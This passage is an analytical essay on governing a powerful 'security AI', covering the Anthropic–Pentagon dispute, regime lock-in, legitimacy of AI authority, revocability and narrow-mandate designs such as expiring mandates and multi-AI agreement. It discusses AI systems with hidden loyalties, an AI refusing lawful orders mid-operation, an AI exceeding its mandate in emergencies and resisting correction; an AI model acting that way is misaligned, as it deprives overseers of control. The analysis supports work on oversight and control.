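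The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for an outside group that supports the Pentagon's side, argues that a company may refuse the government's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says that its two exceptions concern broad types of use.

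The restrictions Anthropic insisted on would have changed little at first if the Pentagon wanted to do neither of the things in dispute, or if existing law already prevented the worst abuses. But laws change, and governments interpret them, so the two sides were arguing about who should decide what is allowed in future.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal shows that one company's refusal may achieve little when the government can go to another.

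The courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The judges split two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and put lives at risk, even without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

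Both rulings remain in effect. The California court's order still blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

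Governments have reason to worry about a supplier's influence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court thought it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This resembles the danger of a hidden loyalty. But Judge Lin found that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the worry would also apply to a more cooperative supplier.

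The appeals court's reasoning complicates the hope that a security AI would refuse to take part in repression. An AI that refuses to spy on citizens can protect them, but refusing a lawful and urgent order can endanger soldiers. If a government drops every supplier whose AI might refuse orders, it will remove this risk to soldiers along with the protection for citizens.

Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than they sound, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. Giving Anthropic those powers would have created a different problem, because citizens cannot vote out a company's chief executive.

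### Why such a regime might last

A government that seized a security AI might be much harder to remove than earlier dictatorships. *Lock-in* means that people can no longer change the arrangement of power they live under. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that revolts have rarely ended totalitarian rule. Nazi rule ended when Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and their successors changed course.

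A security AI could make revolt even harder by finding the organisers before they gathered a crowd, and its machines would not change sides as soldiers sometimes do. It could also reduce the danger of a succession crisis, because a dying ruler could leave instructions for the AI to enforce, and the AI would not age. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with general, human-like abilities could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. Digital information can be copied exactly, so the regime could store many copies of the original AI and use them to check whether the goals of later versions had changed.

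Unlike revolts and succession crises, outside defeat depends on how much of the world the system controls. Suppose a regime faces three risks, revolt, a succession crisis and conquest, and each has a 1% chance of ending it in any year. It will last about 34 years on average. If the AI eliminates revolts and succession crises, the average rises to 100 years. The regime becomes permanent only if it also has no strong foreign enemies left, which is why Caplan worries particularly about world government. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

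That figure is only a guess, and Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is possible without claiming that it is likely. Lock-in would require an AI that kept its goals far more reliably than any existing system does. The ruler's allies might also quarrel over what the AI should be told to preserve, or the ruler might reconsider before making the arrangement permanent. The same methods could protect a democratic constitution, but even a good constitution could do harm if later generations could not amend it.

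### Fewer terrorists or fewer tyrants

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how reducing one risk from AI can increase another. If everyone can use powerful AI, some people may use it to make biological weapons. A government could reduce that danger by restricting the AI to a trusted few, but those few might use it to establish a lasting tyranny.

Invented numbers show how the two risks can move in opposite directions. Suppose each organisation that has the AI has a 1% chance over ten years of letting it leak to terrorists. Each also has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power, and a seizure succeeds if more than half of the organisations join in. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

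| Organisations with the AI | Chance of a leak | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 0.03% | 10.5% |
| 101 | 64% | Practically zero | 64% |

With these numbers, the best choice is to give the AI to a few organisations that can restrain one another. But if there are three companies and one president can give orders to them all, the chance of a seizure goes back up to 10%. The chance of a leak stays at 3%, so the total is 12.7%, which is worse than with one organisation. Having several companies is therefore not enough unless they can refuse orders from the same person.

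The last column gives equal weight to a leak and a seizure, though one may be worse than the other. A leak might kill a thousand people or a billion, and a tyranny might last ten years or become permanent. Anyone using this kind of calculation to choose a policy would have to compare the harms as well as the probabilities.

### The strongest case for centralising anyway

The case for having a single AI is strongest if one leak could kill nearly everyone, because extinction is permanent, while a tyranny may one day end. Even the 3% risk with three organisations might then be unacceptable, and a government might reasonably prefer to keep one copy in one heavily guarded place.

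A single project would also have no domestic competitors to race. Several competing developers have reason to cut short their safety tests, and rival states have reason to attack before one of them gets too far ahead. If a single project included the leading states, it could remove both pressures. It could also answer to courts, legislators and inspectors, whereas the public has little say in what happens inside a private company. (Whether anybody could have a right to so much power is a separate question.)

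A government that refuses to centralise authority now may do so hurriedly after a terrible attack, when frightened citizens are less likely to insist on limits. The resulting system might be more oppressive than one built in calmer times.

A president who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers and police even with a nuclear arsenal, because nuclear weapons cannot find dissidents or arrest judges. A security AI with the power to act could do that work itself. Supporters can also point out that American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 and none has used them to stay in office, but this difference makes that record much less reassuring.

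These arguments are stronger for keeping the AI in one place than for letting one person command it. A government could guard a single copy and still require several independent bodies to approve its use. That would reduce the risk of theft without giving anyone sole control, as long as no president could dismiss everyone who refused to approve it.

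## Whether its authority could be legitimate and revocable

Suppose a security AI works and keeps to its task, and nobody has seized control of it. It orders a country to pull its artillery back from a border, and the country refuses. The AI may be able to force the country to obey, but that does not give it the right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes *de facto* authority, which a government has when people generally obey it because they believe it has a right to rule, from legitimate authority, which depends on whether it really has that right. A security AI could easily have *de facto* authority without legitimate authority.

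### Authority as a service

People already accept decisions from bodies they did not elect. Legislatures let courts overrule them, and they let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Politicians face similar temptations over war, such as ignoring a warning because acting on it would be unpopular. Supporters of a security AI can present it as another expert body that is faster and less self-interested than the existing ones.

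The philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential defence of such arrangements. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. It has to meet two conditions:

- People comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by judging for themselves.
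- The matter is not one where deciding for themselves is more important than deciding well.

An air-defence officer who sees an unidentified aircraft approaching already has strong reasons to stop an attack and to avoid killing airline passengers. If he identifies aircraft correctly 90% of the time and the AI does so 99% of the time, he will do better by obeying the AI, even when he cannot see why it is right. If he obeyed only when he agreed, he would still be right only 90% of the time. This is why Raz thinks an authority's directive should replace a person's own judgement on the matter.

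Raz also stresses coordination. Where a ceasefire line runs often matters less than whether both armies observe the same one, and an AI could choose the line.

However, this kind of authority is piecemeal. An officer who recognises aircraft in his own valley better than the AI does has no duty to obey it when identifying them, and its skill with aircraft gives it no authority over protests. A nation might also care more about deciding for itself whether to fight for independence than about making the choice an AI rates best. Even if Raz is right, his argument supports a narrow mandate much better than a world government.

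People must also be able to know that the authority meets the conditions, because otherwise their obedience is haphazard. The officer can compare the AI's past identifications with what the aircraft turned out to be. That kind of check may not work for an AI meant to prevent wars, because a superb system and a harmful one could produce the same record of warnings and attacks. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) argues that this requirement is hard to meet even for ordinary authorities, partly because it can be unclear what counts as doing better. If a country saves lives by banning protest, for example, whether it has done better depends on the standard used.

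Other critics doubt that usefulness is enough to make authority legitimate. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because of the procedure that produced them, and that Raz's account leaves this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Stephen Darwall's example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by always following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to demand obedience. Supporters of a security AI have a partial reply, because people are not free to disregard the harm of bombing a school in the way they are free to pass up wealth.

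Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would be worse at it than any other candidate. Following their orders lets him slow production, which he has good reason to do, but it would be perverse to say that the Nazis have legitimate authority over him. Similarly, an AI that a conqueror installed by force might help everyone avoid war and still have no right to govern them.

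### Knowing better

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan about the rule of experts, Estlund rejects "because I know best" as an answer to the question but allows that other answers may be satisfactory.

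His reason is that anyone who coerces people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, not counting crazy or vicious ones. Reasonable people can doubt who the experts are, and Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) argues that this doubt defeats the experts' claim to authority even if they do know best.

Being right more often would therefore not strengthen a superintelligence's claim to authority, because Estlund already grants that experts can be right. Its claim would be stronger if its superiority became as obvious as a calculator's, so that no reasonable person could doubt it. That might happen with identifying aircraft, but it is much less likely with choices between lives and liberties, where there is no agreed answer to check against. *Authority and Expertise* also argues that citizens of a single diverse society may have good reason to trust different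 experts, and Americans and Chinese deciding whose AI to obey would differ even more.

Estlund does think knowledge matters. If fairness were all that democracy offered, governments could make decisions by tossing coins, which would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and all reasonable people can see that they do. Supporters of a security AI could claim the same for its decisions, but they would first need evidence that sceptics could check.

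### Guardians and kind masters

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against *guardianship*, rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Dahl thought guardians would need an impossible degree of knowledge and virtue, which no group had ever shown. This objection depends heavily on human limits, and a superintelligence might have the knowledge that people lack. But Dahl also argued, in a 1985 book about the control of nuclear weapons, that strategy involves moral judgements on which experts have no special competence. More intelligence does not remove that difficulty. An AI could correctly forecast that disarming a weak neighbour would lead to fewer deaths than negotiating with it, but people would still have to decide whether the neighbour's freedom was worth the additional deaths.

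The philosopher Philip Pettit's objection rests on his definition of freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master is still a slave. Even without any human failings, a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people in the same way if they had no effective way to contest its decisions, and the more capable it was, the harder contesting them would be. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, for example by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost points out that reform has no obvious target when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs.

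Much of the present world also fails Pettit's standard. Nine governments have nuclear weapons that could kill a farmer in a country without them, and he cannot vote for any of those governments. If a security AI disarmed all nine, he would have one potential master instead of nine and might reasonably prefer that. But the nine governments can restrain one another, and he would have nobody to appeal to against the AI.

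### Whether consent would settle it

The simplest answer to Estlund's question would be that people agreed. Surveys are mixed on whether they would. In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey of 11 countries about giving an AI some seats in the national parliament. 51% of European respondents and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, but 60% of Americans were against. The same year, the polling company Ipsos reported that 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. A security AI with the power to act would have more in common with autonomous weapons than with an AI member of parliament.

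Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither asked about an AI with authority over several countries. Some respondents may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than trust in machines. Even a large majority in favour would show only that the AI was likely to have *de facto* authority. The Chinese respondents who did not support the idea have not consented to it.

Some philosophers argue that people consent tacitly by continuing to live in a country. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship against his will does not consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Although people can sometimes emigrate from a state with great difficulty, nobody could leave the territory of a global AI.

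Supporters might argue instead that consent is unnecessary if the danger is grave enough. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that if technology makes catastrophic coordination failures more likely, one response could be to favour paths that give some actor enough power to stabilise the world. *Functionalist* theories of authority offer a moral basis for this. They hold that a state may rule without consent if its rule is necessary for something morally urgent, such as rescuing people from violent disorder.

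The philosopher A. John Simmons objects with the example of a state that seizes part of its neighbour's territory and then governs it justly. If this still seems wrong, good government is not enough. (Functionalists reply that real annexations nearly always bring injustice, which may be what makes the imaginary one seem wrong.)

Estlund's own theory might justify a security AI's authority, a possibility he does not discuss. He thinks that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, people have the same duties as if they had consented. Refusing consent to an AI might well be wrong if nothing else could prevent human extinction. But this argument, like the functionalist one, requires the AI to be necessary. If treaties verified by inspections or better protection against disease could prevent the same catastrophe, people could refuse the AI without doing anything wrong.

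### Rost's six tests

Rost applies six tests to a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority over one domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and national governments keep authority over everything else. People can override or dissolve the superintelligence, and its mandate lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

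| Test | Question | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS, a tool used in criminal sentencing | No human may be able to follow its reasoning | Structural; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations | May be solvable technically |
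| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | May be solvable technically, but disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | European Commission | Its greater ability is itself unchecked power | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It does everything better, so its mandate grows | Structural; better design may help |
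| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design may help |

The arrangement fails four tests structurally, meaning that the problem would arise in any version of it. Rost thinks better design might help with two of them, such as having several AIs check one another and letting independent reviewers enforce the limits of the mandate. Political theorists have no answer yet for the other two, because they have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled.

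Whether the AI's authority could be legitimate depends on whether its reasoning is merhidden or impossible for anyone to follow. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult it, with written warnings, but could not let it determine a sentence. Disclosure or better research tools could in principle reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding. Rost concedes that legitimacy would be a solvable problem if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely hidden.

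*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when an AI system cannot give comprehensible reasons for them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a good justification may still not be enough, because it shows that a decision was permissible but not that the right body made it in the right way. *Lecture I* (2024) questions whether the most powerful AI systems could satisfy even a basic requirement of publicity.

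Subsidiarity shows how a mandate could grow without anybody breaking the law. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the AI did the first one so well. The AI might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. The mandate might also be vague enough for an AI that defends power stations from hackers to plausibly claim an interest in who works there. Europe's experience suggests that formal objections are a weak defence. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, enough to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support, but did not accept the objection.

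The paper is a preprint, and its conclusions are less firm than they look in the table. Rost rejects any proposal that fails even one test, but admits that existing institutions do not fully pass all six. The UN Security Council would surely fail, since its five permanent members can veto any attempt to remove them. Failing the tests therefore does not show that a security AI would be worse than what the world has now. Rost also applies only one test to each existing institution. A fairer comparison would apply all six to both the Security Council and the AI and compare the results on each.

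Rost anticipates the complaint that a ruler humans cannot understand is bound to fail tests based on theories built for human rulers. He answers that existing institutions get varied results on these tests, so he has not rigged them. But all those institutions consist of people or simple tools. An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow would, almost by definition, fail a test of whether citizens can assess its reasons.

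### Checks that fail together

Rost's most useful observation, that the checks on a superintelligence could all fail at once, holds despite these criticisms. Journalists, legislators and judges would all have to understand what it had done, and if they could not, none of them could check it. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators with their own economists can still question its governor, and the government can appoint a new one, so a weakness in one check does not weaken the others.

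Suppose that a court, a legislature and an inspectorate each have a 20% chance of missing an abuse by the AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 15% of abuses are beyond anyone's understanding, so all three bodies miss them, and that each body independently misses about 6% of the rest. Each body still misses about 20% of abuses overall, but the chance that all three miss an abuse is now about 15%, nearly 19 times higher, and adding a fourth body would hardly reduce it.

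A check that does not require people to understand the AI would help more. For example, its mandate could end on a fixed date unless people renewed it, so its power would lapse even if nobody had detected an abuse. But people would still need to understand its record to decide sensibly whether to renew the mandate.

### The right to revoke and the power to revoke

The AI's authority is *legally* revocable if some body may lawfully end it. How easily that body can do so depends on its voting rule. Suppose five governments share control, and after a scandal each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to end the mandate. If all five must agree to end it, the chance of revocation is 33%. If all five must agree to renew it, any one of them can end it, and the chance rises to 99.97%. But the second rule also lets a single government that hopes to start a war remove everybody's protection.

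People can revoke an AI's authority in practice only if they can carry out the decision and live with the result. The Roman Senate could have a dictator appointed in an emergency, for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war in 16 days and resigned, but four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Rost notes that the earlier arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him and had to live among people who expected him to step down.

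Even if a security AI never resisted being switched off, dependence could take away the practical power. Imagine a country that employs 1,000 experienced security analysts when the AI takes over their work. It stops training new ones, and 8% of those remaining leave each year. With the AI running, the country expects two attacks a year. Without it, a full staff would hold attacks to ten a year, and with no staff there would be 40. If the number rises steadily as staff leave, then:

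| Years since the AI took over | Experienced analysts left | Attacks expected in the first year without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 434 | 27 |
| 20 | 189 | 34 |
| 30 | 82 | 38 |

The law is the same in every row. At first, switching the AI off leads to eight extra attacks a year, which a legislature might accept to get rid of a system that had begun to abuse its power. After 30 years it leads to 36, and few legislators would vote for that. The number rises because the country has saved money on analysts it did not seem to need, without anyone seizing power or planning a lock-in.

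The remedy is to keep funding and practising skills that seem redundant. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, about nine years after dropping the subject, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites that ships rely on. A country with a security AI could similarly switch it off for a week each year and let people do the work, but it would have to accept that attacks the AI would have stopped might succeed that week.

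## Giving the AI a smaller mandate

A government can give a security AI a narrow job, so that the AI does less harm if it fails or somebody seizes it. Supporters of a powerful security AI often compare it with doing nothing and leave out this option. Six designs limit the AI's authority or reduce the need for it, and a government could combine several of them.

| Design | Threat it addresses | Power it creates | Main weakness |
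|---|---|---|---|
| Public conflict warnings | Wars and massacres | Influence over where governments look | Nobody has to act |
| AI that inspects treaty compliance | Arms races and surprise attacks | Detailed knowledge of every party's forces | The same knowledge helps an attacker |
| Several AIs that must agree | Wrongful strikes and hidden loyalties | A veto for each supplier | The AIs may share errors |
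| Checks that reveal one fact | Cheating on treaties; known suspects | Control over which question to ask | Somebody can change the question |
| Defensive technology for everyone | Disease and cyber-attacks | Almost none at the centre | It spreads slowly, and some weapons have no good defence |
| Mandates that expire | Lock-in | Leverage for anyone who can block renewal | The system may outlive the law |

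### Warnings that anyone can read

VIEWS, the conflict forecasting system, already works this way, because it publishes forecasts but cannot give orders. If the model is wrong, aid may go to the wrong district, but outsiders can compare the forecasts with later death tolls and notice the error. Users of VIEWS can also influence what it predicts. OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, records that the developers switched to forecasting the number of deaths while working with the British foreign ministry.

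Nobody has shown that these forecasts prevent wars. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), who work on VIEWS, want to link the forecasts to a UN data hub on support for peace. Researchers could then check whether the places with the worst forecasts received any help, and what happened afterwards.

### Inspection from space

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a way to check limits on American and Russian nuclear forces without sending inspectors, whom Russia no longer wants to admit. It would work in four steps:

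1. Each country declares how many missiles, bombers and warheads it has deployed, and where.
2. The other country picks some missile silos and names a time. The owner opens their doors while a satellite passes overhead.
3. Software compares images from successive passes, counts the bombers at air bases and flags anything that has moved.
4. If the images suggest cheating, a government can show commercial ones to its treaty partners and the public without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

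When an AI flags an image, a rival's experts can examine the image themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an older example of evidence that experts can check. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty told types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and any trained expert could check the measurement. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI will behave well, so it is easier to use AI to help inspectors than to inspect the AI itself.

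The plan is still a proposal, but some evidence suggests it could work. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Small violations would be harder to detect. In one commercial image of open submarine hatches, Morić and Korda cannot tell missile canisters from water seals, and no satellite can distinguish a real warhead from a decoy.

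Other weapons are much harder to inspect without giving away secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, according to War on the Rocks, that the access needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Missile silos are large and visible from space anyway, but in a biology laboratory, permitted and forbidden work may use the same rooms, so an inspector has to see almost everything. AI could make this worse because the tools that help inspectors also help spies, as the title of *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests.

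Weak inspection has its own dangers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that when inspection is weak, states have less reason to fear punishment and more reason to cheat first, because they expect others to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews many possible checks for treaties that would limit AI itself, but finds that researchers have barely examined how to put them into practice.

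### Several AIs that have to agree

A government could buy AIs from different companies and use force only when they agree. A hidden loyalty in one company's AI would then not be enough to start an attack. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recommends having several suppliers of military AI to protect against coups.

Suppose three AIs each detect 90% of missile attacks, and each wrongly reports one on 1% of quiet days. If their errors are independent, the results depend on the voting rule:

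| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | 10% | 1 quiet day in 100 |
| Two of three agree | 3% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| All three agree | 27% | 1 in a million |

Requiring all three AIs to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses more than a quarter of the attacks and lets an enemy paralyse the defence by deceiving only one AI. A government could reasonably alert a commander when two AIs agree, but require all three to agree and the commander to approve before anyone fires.

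It is hard to build systems that fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Modern AIs often learn from much of the same text, which is another reason they might fail together. Airliners have used differently designed control computers for decades, but no government seems to have publicly required independently built AIs to agree before it uses force.

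### Checks that reveal only one fact

*Structured transparency* means letting someone learn the answer to a specified question without seeing the data behind it. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a design by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues for confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its structure or composition.

A simplified example shows how such a check is possible. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 340 to the reading on a radiation counter, and the owner wants to keep that number secret. The owner loads the counter with 660 beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The inspector sees only the total. A fake that adds 200 would bring it to 860 and fail the check.

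The owner could cheat by loading 800 for the fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sealed counters, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the suspect warhead and which on a warhead taken from a missile on duty. An owner who has adjusted one counter to suit a fake will fail half the time. The chance of getting away with it ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. (The method assumes that the warhead from the missile is real.)

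An agency could use similar mathematics to learn which names on its list of suspects also appear on an airline's passenger list, without seeing the other passengers' names. The danger is that somebody will later change what the system searches for. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would compare photos that iPhone users stored in its cloud with a database of known images of child abuse. Apple would have learned nothing about the photos in an account until about 30 of them matched. Critics replied that a government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as political posters, and that the technology would then hide a search for dissidents. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A security AI would need an independent body to control what it searches for, because the mathematics would not protect people whom a ruler chose to target.

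### Buterin's defence without a centre

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", as an alternative to central policing. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that people should speed up technologies that protect everyone without giving more power to a central authority. If attacking is easy, someone can present himself as a protector and stay in charge permanently. Making defence easier weakens the case for such a protector.

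Buterin directs part of this argument at the wearable surveillance devices in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, replying that central authorities are often the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air and most people respond to cheap virus detectors. An example with invented numbers shows why partial cooperation could be enough. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. Air filters halve this to 1.25, but new cases still grow ninefold over ten rounds of infection. If 60% of people then take precautions that halve the infections they would pass on, and the other 40% do nothing, the figure drops to 0.875 and new cases fall by about three-quarters over ten rounds. This decline doesn't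 depend on finding the person who released the virus.

Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air, but he does not show that either has stopped an outbreak. Repairing shared software is probably the best-developed example of his approach. He also admits that many protective tools are hard to fund because everybody benefits from them whether or not they pay. Vaccines and air filters don't protect people from nuclear bombs, so preventing a nuclear attack still depends on controlling materials and deterring states.

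### Mandates that expire

If a mandate has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must get it renewed. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless they are reauthorised, and gives the satellite network Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, so an expiry date may make a project easier to start as well as to end.

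The United States put an expiry date on one of its surveillance laws. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans, which the FBI can search. At each renewal, members of both parties have pressed for stronger privacy protections, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). In 2026 they could not agree. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (AP, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

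The surveillance continued because a court had authorised it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027, and the law allows such an authorisation to run its full term. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

The deadline still gave reformers leverage, but they had to argue without important evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court had found problems with how analysts searched for Americans' messages, and the government missed a September deadline to publish the ruling or a summary. Unrelated disputes also blocked renewal. Democrats refused to support the extension because of President Trump's choice of acting intelligence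 director, and Trump later tied renewal to an elections bill.

A security AI should therefore shut down on its expiry date, and no second permission should keep it running. Buterin has proposed something similar for pausing AI development. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Nobody could exempt one country's machines, because the same signatures would authorise every machine.

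Using this in a defence system would create a new weakness. If each body has a 99.9% chance of signing on time in a given week, there is about a 14% chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year. An enemy could also try to cause a shutdown by attacking a signatory. A longer period between signatures, with some warning before the deadline, would reduce these dangers, but stopping a system that was going wrong would take longer.

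### A UN mission considers an offer

Imagine a UN mission that protects 400 villages from armed groups, which carry out four attacks a week on average. The mission has 12 patrol teams, and each can guard one village for a week. A company offers an AI that predicts which villages armed groups will attack. It advertises a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

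The mission first sets the level of delegation at "warn". Every Monday the AI may list villages at risk. It may not name individuals, direct patrols or send its list to the national army, which might use it to make arrests.

The next choice is the baseline the AI has to beat. At present, officers send the teams to the 12 villages with the most recent attacks, which puts a team in the right place for 26 out of 104 attacks in half a year. The AI costs as much as three more teams. If those teams did as well as the others, they would raise the total to about 32, so that is the number the AI has to beat.

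The number of teams limits how many false alarms the mission can tolerate. At the advertised error rates, the AI would flag about 43 villages a week and be right about fewer than four. The mission can guard only 12, so it asks the company for exactly 12 names a week, or 312 in half a year. Even a perfect list would include 208 false alarms, because there are only 104 attacks to predict.

The mission then runs a sealed trial. For 26 weeks, the company gives its list to auditors each Monday, while officers choose villages as before without seeing it. The auditors count attacks that a patrol turned back, but they cannot count those that a patrol's presence deterred. This makes the officers look slightly worse than they are, which favours the company. Before the trial, the mission sets the pass mark at 41. If attacks are independent, an AI no better than three extra teams would reach 41 by luck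 about once in 20 trials.

| Method | Attacks correctly predicted, out of 104 | False alarms | Precision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with 12 teams | 26 | 286 | 8% | Present arrangement |
| Officers with 15 teams (estimate) | About 32 | About 358 | 8% | What the same money would buy |
| AI with 12 teams, poor result | 30 | 282 | 10% | Refuse |
| AI with 12 teams, good result | 50 | 262 | 16% | Accept for one year |

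If the AI predicts 30 attacks, the mission should refuse the offer, even though the AI did better than the mission's officers. Three more teams would probably do at least as well and could also evacuate the wounded. The mission should also refuse if the company will not agree to a sealed trial.

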